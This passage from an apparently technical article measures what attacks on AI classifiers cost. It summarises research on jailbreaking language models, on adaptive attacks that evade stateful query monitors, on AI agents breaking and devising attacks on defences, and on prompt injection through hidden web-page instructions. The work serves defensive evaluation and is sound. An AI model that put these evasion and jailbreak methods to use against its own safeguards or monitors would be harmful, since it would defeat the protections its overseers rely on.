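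where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts the flagged ones, c₀ is the basic price of a query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flag.

Earlier attacks tried to reduce only Q_total. Debenedetti and colleagues measured several on an undefended ImageNet classifier, counting a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the label the attacker wanted to avoid. In every attack, at least half the queries were flagged. At 8/255, an attack called HopSkipJump typically needed 3,591 queries, 1,789 of them flagged. RayS had a higher share of flagged queries but needed only 328 queries, 244 of them flagged.

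Attacks that see only labels often have to find where the classifier's answer changes on a line between an accepted picture and a blocked one. The fastest method halves the range with each query, but about half of those queries are blocked. An attacker can instead start at the accepted picture and move along the line in small steps until a query is blocked. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking, using only a few eggs. A compromise is to take large steps until a query is blocked, then small steps within the last large one.

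The table compares the methods on a line with 1,000 positions. An ordinary query costs 1, each flag adds an extra cost, and the last three columns give the total for different values of that extra cost.

| Method | Queries | Flagged | Flag costs 10 | Flag costs 1,000 | Flag costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the range | 10 | about 5 | 60 | 5,010 | 50,010 |
| Large steps, then small | up to 63 | 2 | 83 | 2,063 | 20,063 |
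| Small steps only | up to 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Halving works best when flags cost the attacker little, so the best attack depends on how the service punishes its users. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. They rebuilt several attacks to avoid flags, which reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

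They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach a typical change of 32/255, which is visible but leaves the content recognisable, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The rebuilt version needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Under that rule, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts per picture and the rebuilt one about 12. The rebuilt attack needs more queries in total, but it is cheaper if each flag adds at least about the cost of one ordinary query.

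Avoiding flagged queries isn't always worth the extra unflagged ones. For attacks that measure changes by ℓ2 distance, the version with the fewest flagged queries cut them by less than half and made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises such attacks for treating unflagged queries as free, since they can make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. It proposes attacks that an attacker can adjust to any ratio between the prices of flagged and unflagged queries.

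A service can also watch for repeated similar queries. In 2019 Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed comparing each query with the same account's earlier ones and banning accounts that keep sending near-copies. Blacklight, a 2022 defence by Li and colleagues, compares queries across all accounts, so opening new ones doesn't help an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against such monitors. Moving along a line in small steps sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which these monitors are designed to detect.

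But adaptive attacks have evaded the monitors too. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues adapted six existing attacks to probe how a monitor responds and then select queries it won't detect. Success rates against recent monitors rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a reasonable number of queries. A defender who relies on a monitor to make queries expensive should therefore measure the cost with an adaptive attack.

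### Measuring the cost in human hours

When people have to find the failures themselves, an evaluator can time how long they take. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to block any sentence in which a story's character is injured. Contractors wrote sentences that fooled it, and the researchers trained it on those sentences. The table shows the average time contractors took to find a new failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

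| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without a software tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With a tool that helped them edit | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The training doubled the time needed to fool the classifier, but the tool offset most of that gain. A contractor with the tool took 26 minutes to fool the trained classifier, only six minutes longer than a contractor without it took to fool the original. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the cost of finding one failure with the tool rose from about $4 to about $9. The project assumed that a single failure could be catastrophic, so 26 minutes per failure is very little.

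Timing people was still informative, because the usual error rate was the same for both classifiers, which each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries on ordinary test sentences. A weakness of timing is that people differ in skill, so in their main comparison of classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day without revealing which one it was.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, uses expert hours in a similar way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on one system and over seven hours on the other, a 40-fold increase. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers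 lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

The time depends heavily on what the attacker wants. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Both times are for experts, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI explains that the developer of an open-weight model no longer hosts it and so can't fix weaknesses that people find later. AISI also warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

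Developers publish similar figures. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen conversations about weapons. They paid people to look for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all eight test questions.

| Version | Universal jailbreaks found | Time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 4 in 695,000 queries | 27 hours on average |
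| New design | 1 in 226,000 queries | 100 hours |
| Less expensive version of the new design | none in 569,000 queries | – |
| Final version | none | over 1,700 hours in total without success |

The increase from 27 to 100 hours is weak evidence because the 100 hours come from one success and the participants reported their own times. Both figures also leave out the hours of people who found nothing. The number of queries per universal jailbreak rose only from about 174,000 to 226,000.

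Participants spent 1,700 hours attacking the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives a rough minimum for the cost of one. If they would eventually find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, we can be 95% confident that each would take them more than about 570 hours on average. At $100 an hour, that is $57,000, close to the $50,000 in the example of reuse, and the attacker could use the jailbreak many times. But the estimate covers only attackers like the participants. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the less expensive version, with substantial effort and automated tools, although nobody in the programme did.

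### What AI agents do to the price of expertise

Expert labour for testing the defences of image classifiers is already fairly cheap. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini says he can tell in two days whether such a defence works, but that probably nobody can yet do the same for language models. At $100 an hour, two working days cost $1,600. If AI agents can do this work, anyone can buy it for much less.

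Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench*, using 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to return altered versions of the pictures within a fixed perturbation budget. The agent succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

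The agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples but only 6 of the 51 published implementations. The agent running on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the teaching examples and 11 of the published implementations. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At $0.51 per attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's six successes on published code cost about $4.30 each, including the failed attempts, which is less than 1% of the price of a two-day expert review.

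Many of the failures came from trouble running the code rather than from robust defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't get a usable version of the classifier running for 20 of the 51 implementations, half of its 40 failures. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. A defender can't count this incompatibility as protection, because it disappears as soon as somebody updates the code.

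The published version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the best combination of agents broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of the teaching examples. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. At a 37% success rate, an attacker who tries agents first and hires an expert only when they fail still pays about $1,000 per defence on average, about a third less than without agents. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so 37% is best read as a minimum.

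*Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents can also invent attacks. Its agents devised attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods, and it argues that every new defence should be tested against such agents. A later version of the paper reports that the best of these algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of test requests against one safeguard model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The agents worked with a fixed compute budget, so they can make an attack more effective for the same computation and also replace the expert who would have designed it.

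Agents mostly reduce D, the cost of discovery. That saving matters most to an attacker with few targets, who cannot spread an expert's fee over a million uses. A spammer who already pays 2.5 cents per picture would save at most 0.4 cents on each.

### Rating an attack by effort

Testing laboratories have graded attacks by effort for decades under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. An evaluator scores five factors and adds the scores to get the attack potential an attacker needs. The table gives the range of points in the standard's general method and illustrative scores for two attacks on AI systems.

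| Factor | Lowest | Highest | One-month GPU search with public weights and code | Seven hours of expert work through an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (over six months) | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to very few insiders) | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) | 0 | 1 |
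| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-built devices) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7 | 7 |

A total of up to 9 is "basic", 10 to 13 is "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 is "moderate", 20 to 24 is "high", and above 24 is "beyond high". To pass the strictest level of testing, a product must have no exploitable weakness that the laboratory rates at 24 or below. Both attacks in the table rate as basic, so neither system would count as hard to break by the smart-card industry's standards.

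The rating would settle some arguments about classifiers, because a defender would have to state a threat model and a claim of resistance to "moderate" attackers would mean roughly the same thing for different products. The method for smart cards also gives separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it, which fits the difference between the first person to break a defence and everyone who downloads the code.

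The scale would not replace a measurement of computation. The month-long search costs about $2,000 on one GPU. If the work can run in parallel, 30 GPUs finish it in a day for the same money, and the attack loses its four points for time. If the evaluator counts 30 GPUs as specialised equipment, however, that adds four points back. The scale is also too coarse to capture the differences that red teams report. Ten minutes and seven hours both score zero for time, so AISI's 40-fold improvement would hardly change the score.

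The total also leaves out the perturbation budget and the success rate. An attack that fools a classifier on 5% of pictures with a change of 16/255 could get the same score as one that fools it on 90% with a change of 2/255. A high rating is also only as reliable as the laboratory's search for an easier attack.

AI agents make the expertise score especially hard to assign. The seven hours of expert work score seven points, six of them for expertise. If a layman with an agent could do the same work in a day, the attack would score one point, even though the system under attack had not changed.

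## Asking what happens when both sides spend more

All the costs so far describe one attack on one defence at one time, so they don't show how the cost of an attack changes as both sides use more computation. Suppose two defended classifiers each take $2,000 of GPU time to break. Doubling the computation used for training doubles the computation needed to attack the first classifier, but raises it by only a tenth for the second. If the price of GPU time then halves and both defenders use the saving to double their training, an attack on the first classifier still costs $2,000, but an attack on the second costs $1,100.

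### What a slope below 1 means

Let D be the computation the defender spends and A the computation an attack needs to reach a fixed success rate. A simple model of how they are related is

A = k · Dˢ

This relationship is a straight line with slope s on a plot with logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent multiplying by equal factors. Doubling D multiplies A by 2ˢ.

| Slope | Attack cost when the defender doubles spending | Extra defence needed to double the attack cost | Extra defence needed to raise it 1,000 times |
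|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 4× | 1,000,000× |
| 0.8 | 1.7× | 2.4× | 5,600× |
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 1,000× |
| 1.2 | 2.3× | 1.8× | 320× |

If the slope is below 1 and both sides double their computation, the attacker's success rate rises. At a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker has twice the computation but needs only 1.4 times as much to keep the same success rate. The slope doesn't show which side uses more computation in total, because that also depends on k.

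### Measuring the slope for text classifiers

The most thorough measurement comes from language models that act as classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of models to choose between two labels. The Pythia models had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Four tasks needed some judgement, such as deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, or which of two conversations is more helpful or more harmless. The two mechanical tasks were checking whether two passwords match and finding the longer of two words. In a seventh test, the researchers put harmful questions to the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and counted how often an attack got an answer.

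The attacker could only add a few tokens to the end of the text, so the attack was limited by the number of tokens instead of ε. Howe and colleagues used three attacks. RandomToken tries random strings of ten tokens until one succeeds. GCG, the gradient attack from the jailbreak tests, also used ten tokens here. BEAST needs no gradients and builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

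Making a model larger didn't reliably protect it. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on word lengths.

Extra attack computation had a much steadier effect. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew roughly as a power of the computation spent, and that power varied with the model and task. If it were 1, an attack that works 2% of the time would work 17% of the time with ten times the computation and 67% with a hundred times.

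Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, up to the 11.6-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each round they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. They lengthened the attack from 8 GCG steps to 64 over the course of training because the model soon resisted the short version. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%.

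To compare models of different sizes, they divided all computation by the amount used in the model's pretraining, its original training on general text. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens. An attack step also takes computation in proportion to the number of parameters, so model size cancels out of the ratio. On an email of 200 tokens, one GCG step uses about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the pretraining computation, and about 34 steps use a millionth of it.

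Adversarial training clearly helped even when it used only 0.001% of pretraining compute. In spam classification, an attack using 0.0001% of pretraining compute fooled the classifier half the time before this training and less than 10% of the time afterwards.

For each model, they plotted the computation an attack needed to reach a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. Every slope was below 1, though they gave no numerical values. A defender who doubles the computation used for adversarial training therefore forces the attacker to use more, but less than twice as much.

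Howe and colleagues tested 500 examples, so with a 2% threshold, the slope describes the computation needed to fool the classifier on about the ten easiest. Getting one particular email past the filter could take far more computation, and the amount could grow at a different rate.

### Larger models and the remaining gap

Increasing model size favoured the defender. If two developers spend the same share of their model's pretraining computation on adversarial training, an attacker usually needs to spend a larger share to fool the bigger model. Howe and colleagues conclude that, if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more computation than defending it. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher.

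That point is still a long way off. In Howe and colleagues' spam plots, adversarial training takes roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² of the compute used for pretraining, and an attack on one email takes roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. The two amounts still differed by orders of magnitude after a nearly 900-fold increase in model size, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

Adam Gleave, a co-author of the paper and head of the research organisation FAR.AI, described this gap while the work was still in progress, saying in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) that defenders have to use "orders of magnitude more compute" than attackers. Gleave then thought that doubling adversarial training would double the compute an attack needs, which the final paper revised to less than double. Gleave also doubted that model size changed the balance much, because bigger models are harder to exploit but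 also more valuable targets.

The gap compares the defender's whole training run with an attack on a single email, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Adversarial training consists largely of running attacks. The largest Pythia model went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60, so the defender attacked between 1,000 and 12,000 examples. Attacking that many takes thousands of times as much computation as attacking one.

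In dollars, both amounts are small. For a Pythia model with 1.3 billion parameters, at the H100 price and speed assumed earlier, a defence that uses a thousandth of the pretraining compute costs about $18, and an attack that uses a ten-millionth costs about 0.18 cents. If 2% of attacks succeed, each success costs the attacker about 9 cents, so 200 successes cost as much as the entire defence. A mail provider that receives millions of attacked emails could find this a good bargain, but one that a single bad email could ruin would not.

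Nobody has as thoroughly measured comparable slopes for defended image classifiers. Howe and colleagues cite two image studies that found predictable gains from more adversarial computation but concluded that scale alone is not a full solution. A 2024 project, AdvXL, adversarially trained an image model with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The model reached 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet, more than ten points above earlier work. AutoAttack is a fixed test, though, so this result doesn't show how fast the computation needed for a stronger attack would rise.

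### Letting the model think for longer

A defender can also spend computation after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can let it write more of them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They did no adversarial training for these tasks. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort separately and measured the attacks' success rate for each combination.

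In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage written by the attacker. The attacker wanted it to answer 42, or the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the passage with examples of the desired mistake. Longer passages worked better, but at any given length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes the success rate rose first, because a model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by seven.

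The success rate also fell to zero in most versions of a more realistic test, in which the model read a web page containing the answer to a question along with hidden instructions to output "COMPROMISED" instead.

Longer reasoning didn't help the target model when another language model rewrote forbidden requests. The attacking model had up to 25 attempts but needed only a few, however long the target reasoned. It often turned the request into a general question that the target's rules allowed it to answer, and the automatic grader still counted the answer as a successful attack. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame the grading rather than a lack of robustness. This is plausible, and such rewrites resemble an image attack that changes the image's true class. But it means the test can't show that reasoning protects against real misuse.

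An attacker with the model's weights could also do well by using "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers that the attacker feeds to the model in place of words and adjusts by gradient descent. Longer reasoning helped the model resist in nearly every such test, but an attacker who could add enough unrestricted soft tokens soon succeeded almost every time.

Forty people also tried to get forbidden answers from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the average stayed at about 16 across the three levels in between. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

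Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that reduced o1-mini's reasoning, which made it easier to fool. A monitor can look for unusually short reasoning. But OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a summary of the same work, adds that attackers can sometimes get the model to waste its reasoning, in which case the defender spends computation without gaining protection.

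### Whether reasoning helps only models that are already robust

Extra reasoning also helped little against attacks on images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that, on pictures altered by up to 16/255, the attack success rate against a version of o1 that accepts images fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. They propose that computation spent at answering time helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. A model that can't make sense of an altered picture can't follow an instruction to resist it, however long it reasons. Adversarial training should therefore make later reasoning more useful.

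McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA had no adversarial training, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot. PGD altered a picture until the model gave a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The researchers added computation in a crude way, by putting a correct description of the object in the prompt, telling the model to trust it over the picture, and repeating it up to five times. The table shows the average number of PGD steps the attack needed.

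| Model and budget | No description | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| FARE, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |

The most robust model gained most, as the hypothesis predicts, and FARE gained more steps at the smaller budget, which is closer to its training budget. But most of Delta2's gain came from adding the first copy of the description. Going from one copy to five raised the average only from 50.8 to 63.2 steps, with standard errors of 9.8 and 8.4, so the extra copies may have had no effect. Also, 63 steps is very short for an image attack.

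A second experiment used 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. Each model classified the pictures with and without writing out its reasoning first.

| Model | Unaltered, no reasoning | Unaltered, with reasoning | Altered, no reasoning | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
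| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues point out that reasoning led to statistically significant improvements on altered pictures only for FARE and Delta2, but both improved by about as much on unaltered pictures. The attack lowered FARE's score by 5.5 points with or without reasoning, and it didn't hurt Delta2 in either case. Reasoning made these models better classifiers in general, and there is no sign that it reduced the attack's damage.

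The strongest support comes from a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. When McDonald and colleagues let it write thousands of tokens per picture, its accuracy on altered pictures rose significantly only if they had first adversarially trained the part that processes images. Two ordinary models with 72 and 90 billion parameters gained 5 points and half a point from reasoning. Neither gain was significant, so greater size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training. The hypothesis is reasonable, but so far the evidence comes from a few models and short attacks.

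### Replications on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the text experiments on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting the model off or prompting it to continue. QwQ-32B ignored instructions hidden in a document about 35% of the time at the shortest length and about 75% at the longest. Its success rate at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. As in OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning made little difference to harmful requests.

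Longer reasoning made hidden instructions less likely to succeed, but it took much more computation. The reasoning limit rose 160-fold, a little over seven doublings, and each doubling cut the attacker's odds of success by about a fifth on average. The attacks came from fixed collections, so the attacker never adapted to the longer reasoning.

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted what the models wrote in their reasoning as well as in their answers. One 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They attribute the drop to the extra tokens, each of which gives the model another chance to write something the attacker wants. If that risk is 1 in 10,000 per token, the chance of it happening at least once is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

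How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret password has leaked once it appears in visible reasoning, even if the final answer leaves it out. But a hidden instruction may do no harm if the model mentions it and then refuses to follow it. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes extract it, and that a model using tools while it reasons can take a harmful action before it answers.

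### Paying once or paying on every input

Adversarial training and longer reasoning differ in when the defender pays. If training costs T and extra reasoning costs r per input, a defender who uses both pays

T + n · r

for n inputs. Suppose a model has 32 billion parameters. Adversarial training that takes a thousandth of a pretraining run on 300 billion tokens costs about $440 at the H100 price. Lengthening one answer's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens costs about 0.8 cents, and probably more in practice, since generating text one token at a time often uses a GPU inefficiently. After about 57,000 inputs, the reasoning has cost more than the training. A service that handles a million inputs a day gets there in less than an hour and a half.

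As with slow image defences, the defender also pays for longer reasoning on harmless inputs. A defender could save money by using longer reasoning only on suspicious inputs, but attackers would then try to make their inputs look harmless. However, longer reasoning often improves ordinary answers, so a developer may already be paying for it.

Training is a one-time use of computation only while the attacks stay the same. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against an attacker's tokens at the end of the text, then moved those tokens elsewhere. The larger models kept most of their protection when the tokens came 90% of the way through, but no model size was reliably protected when they came at the start. A defender who wants to cover the new position has to train again, and every new model needs its own training. The main advantage of longer reasoning is that it needs no advance knowledge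 of the attack.

### How far the trends can be extended

A slope measured with one attack predicts how much computation that attack needs. If someone invents an attack that needs a thousandth of the computation, the line keeps its slope but drops by a factor of 1,000. At a slope of 0.5, the defender would have to use a million times as much computation to bring the attacker's requirement back to its old level. The theorem by Gluch and colleagues has the same slope, since its guarantee covers attackers with about the square root of the defender's resources.

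Attacks may well improve, especially now that AI agents can devise them. Howe and colleagues report that the slopes were even worse for the defender when the attacker used a method or position missing from the training. They also warn that resisting today's best attacks doesn't guarantee safety once attackers can run them for longer.

The line can also move in the defender's favor. GCG is a slow way to find training examples, and Howe and colleagues mention faster methods that alter a model's internal values instead of searching for words. If examples from those methods protect a classifier equally well, the defender can use less computation to make attacks equally demanding, and the slope might change. Many services also combine adversarial training with separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Nobody knows the slope for that combination, because Howe and colleagues measured adversarial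 training alone.

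## Writing the verdict and reporting the evaluation

After the measurements, the evaluator has to write a few sentences about the defence that other people will rely on. The steps below lead from the claim to those sentences:

1. Write down the claim: the distance measure, ε, the accuracy, the attacker's access and any compute limit. If the defender gave no ε or no accuracy, there is nothing to refute, and the evaluator can only report measurements. If the defender gave no compute limit, treat the claim as an existence claim.
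2. Reload the saved pictures, measure how far each one is from its original, and run the unmodified defence on them. Count any picture that exceeds ε as a failed attack. This catches bugs like the one in Zhang and colleagues' first version.
3. Add up the computation for every attempt, including the failures. If accuracy has already fallen below the figure in an existence claim, that claim is false, and the remaining steps affect only what the evaluator writes about cost.
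4. Look for a cheaper attack. If one works, go back to step 2 with it. If none does, record which checks the attack passed.
5. Compare the cheapest successful attack with the declared attacker, whose limit may be a number of evaluations, a sum of money or an attack-potential rating. If the attack needs more than the limit, the cost claim survives, and the evaluator records by what factor.
6. Word the result so that it includes ε, the accuracy left and the largest budget tried.

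### Testing an invented defence

The defence and numbers in this example are invented. A developer publishes a CIFAR-10 classifier that makes no random choices and labels 90% of unaltered pictures correctly. The developer claims a robust accuracy of at least 80% at 2/255 and at least 50% at 8/255 against an attacker with full white-box access. An evaluator takes 1,000 test pictures, attacks the 900 that the classifier gets right, and allows up to 10³, 10⁵ or 10⁷ gradient evaluations per picture.

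The attack program saves its results as ordinary image files, which rounds the colour values to whole levels. When the evaluator reloads the files, every change is within the budget, but the rounding has caused the classifier to label 12 of the pictures correctly again. The evaluator counts those 12 as failed attacks.

The evaluator then looks for an attack that needs less computation. PGD on the full defence left 63% accuracy at 8/255 with 10⁵ evaluations. Splitting the same number of evaluations between PGD and an attack on a simplified copy of the defence lowered that to 55%. The table shows the accuracy left after both attacks.

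| ε | Up to 10³ evaluations | Up to 10⁵ | Up to 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| 8/255 | 68% | 55% | 31% |

With the large network and the H100 price assumed earlier, these limits cost about 0.05 cents, 5 cents and $5.25 per picture. At 2/255, going from 10⁵ to 10⁷ evaluations did not lower accuracy any further, so the curve has levelled off for these attacks. At 8/255, the same increase lowered accuracy by 24 points and the curve is still falling, so the true robust accuracy may be well below 31%.

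If the developer made an existence claim, the evaluator can write: "The claim of 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 is false. Attacks with up to 10⁷ gradient evaluations per picture reduced accuracy to 31% on 1,000 test pictures, and it was still falling. At 2/255 the same attacks left accuracy at 84%, which neither contradicts nor proves the claim of 80%." Neither the price of $5.25 nor the sampling error, which is about three points either way with 1,000 pictures, changes this verdict.

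Suppose instead that the developer had stated in advance that the figures hold against attackers who use at most 10⁵ evaluations per picture, because the expected attackers are spammers who earn just under five cents from each picture. The verdict would then be: "The attacks did not refute the cost claim. With up to 10⁵ evaluations per picture, they reduced accuracy to 84% at 2/255 and 55% at 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 50% with about 300,000 evaluations and to 31% with 10⁷." The margin is very thin, because an attack three times as efficient would refute the claim.

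The evaluator should also ask whether the claim helps the person who uses the classifier, because a cost claim can pass every test even when the classifier gives little protection against the attacker described in the claim. A spammer rarely needs to get one particular picture through. A spammer who gives up on each picture after 1,000 evaluations still gets 220 of the 900 past the classifier, at no more than 0.2 cents per success, and makes a good profit. This is consistent with the developer's claim, which allows for errors on up to half the pictures at 8/255.

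If the developer never mentioned computation, the verdict is the same as for the existence claim. The developer may object that no spammer would pay $5.25 for one picture. That may well be true, and the evaluator should publish the price, but the objection is a new claim. Once the developer attaches a number to that claim, the evaluator should test it on fresh pictures and search again for cheaper attacks, because the developer chose the number after seeing these results.

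### What to report

The table above contains a few points from two curves that *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) recommends as the main way to present results. One curve plots accuracy against ε for a fixed number of attack steps or queries. The other plots accuracy against the number of steps or queries for a fixed ε. In the paper's example, two defences fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. Their worst-case accuracy is the same, and only the curve of accuracy against iterations distinguishes them.

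Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models, and some rankings changed with ε. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate under attack than ordinary adversarial training at an ε of 0.05 (about 13 levels) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38 levels).

A curve of accuracy against computation describes only the attack that produced it. One of the defences, RSE, adds random noise inside the network. At 8/255 it kept 79.7% accuracy against NES, a black-box attack limited to 20,000 queries. Another black-box attack with the same limit lowered accuracy to 48.6%, and a white-box attack with 20 steps lowered it to 23.5%. Someone who plotted only NES would conclude that 20,000 queries barely hurt the defence. A better curve shows the lowest accuracy that any combination of attacks reaches within each budget. The budgets also need to be large enough to show whether the curve levels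 off. Dong and colleagues stopped one of their white-box curves on CIFAR-10 at 40 iterations, which was too early to tell.

The evaluator has to check separately at each ε whether accuracy has levelled off. In *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence, doubling the attack's random draws per step from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.06 points at ε = 1/255 and by 6.34 points at ε = 8/255. An evaluator who had tested only the smaller ε might have stopped at 20 draws with some confidence, but at the larger ε, more draws would probably have lowered accuracy a good deal further.

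Besides the two curves, a useful report includes:

- The largest budget tried at each ε, even where the attack failed.
- The cost of searching for an adversarial example, separately from the cost of submitting it.
- The defender's own cost, both for training and for each answer.
- The accuracy on unaltered pictures. A defence that lowers it may be a bad bargain where attacks are rare.
- The share of pictures that survive every attack. If a classifier gets 90% of unaltered pictures right and two attacks each leave 60%, the two together could leave as little as 30%. The cost of the combination is the sum of both attacks' costs.
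- The settings of each attack and how the evaluator chose them, along with the code, the trained model and the altered pictures.

Carlini and colleagues ask for most of the items on accuracy and settings, but not for a full account of the resources an attack uses. They also report that when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested the defences from a 2018 conference, rebuilding those without published code took five times as long as attacking the rebuilt versions. An evaluator who records labour should therefore list rebuilding separately, since it is no longer needed once somebody publishes the code.

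### Benchmarks with a fixed budget

Few evaluators can run 10⁷ gradient evaluations per picture, and results obtained with different amounts of computation are hard to compare. Benchmarks make results comparable by giving every model the same test. AutoAttack makes up to 19 white-box runs of 100 iterations each on a picture, then up to 5,000 black-box queries. Because it needs no tuning, a developer can't make a defence look good by choosing weak settings.

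On ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's fixed budget weakens the attack very little. AutoAttack failed to beat the published figure on only one of the 49 models. The original paper's attack on that model used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 iterations in total, about 19 times AutoAttack's maximum of 1,900. It left 52.81% accuracy, compared with 52.84% for AutoAttack.

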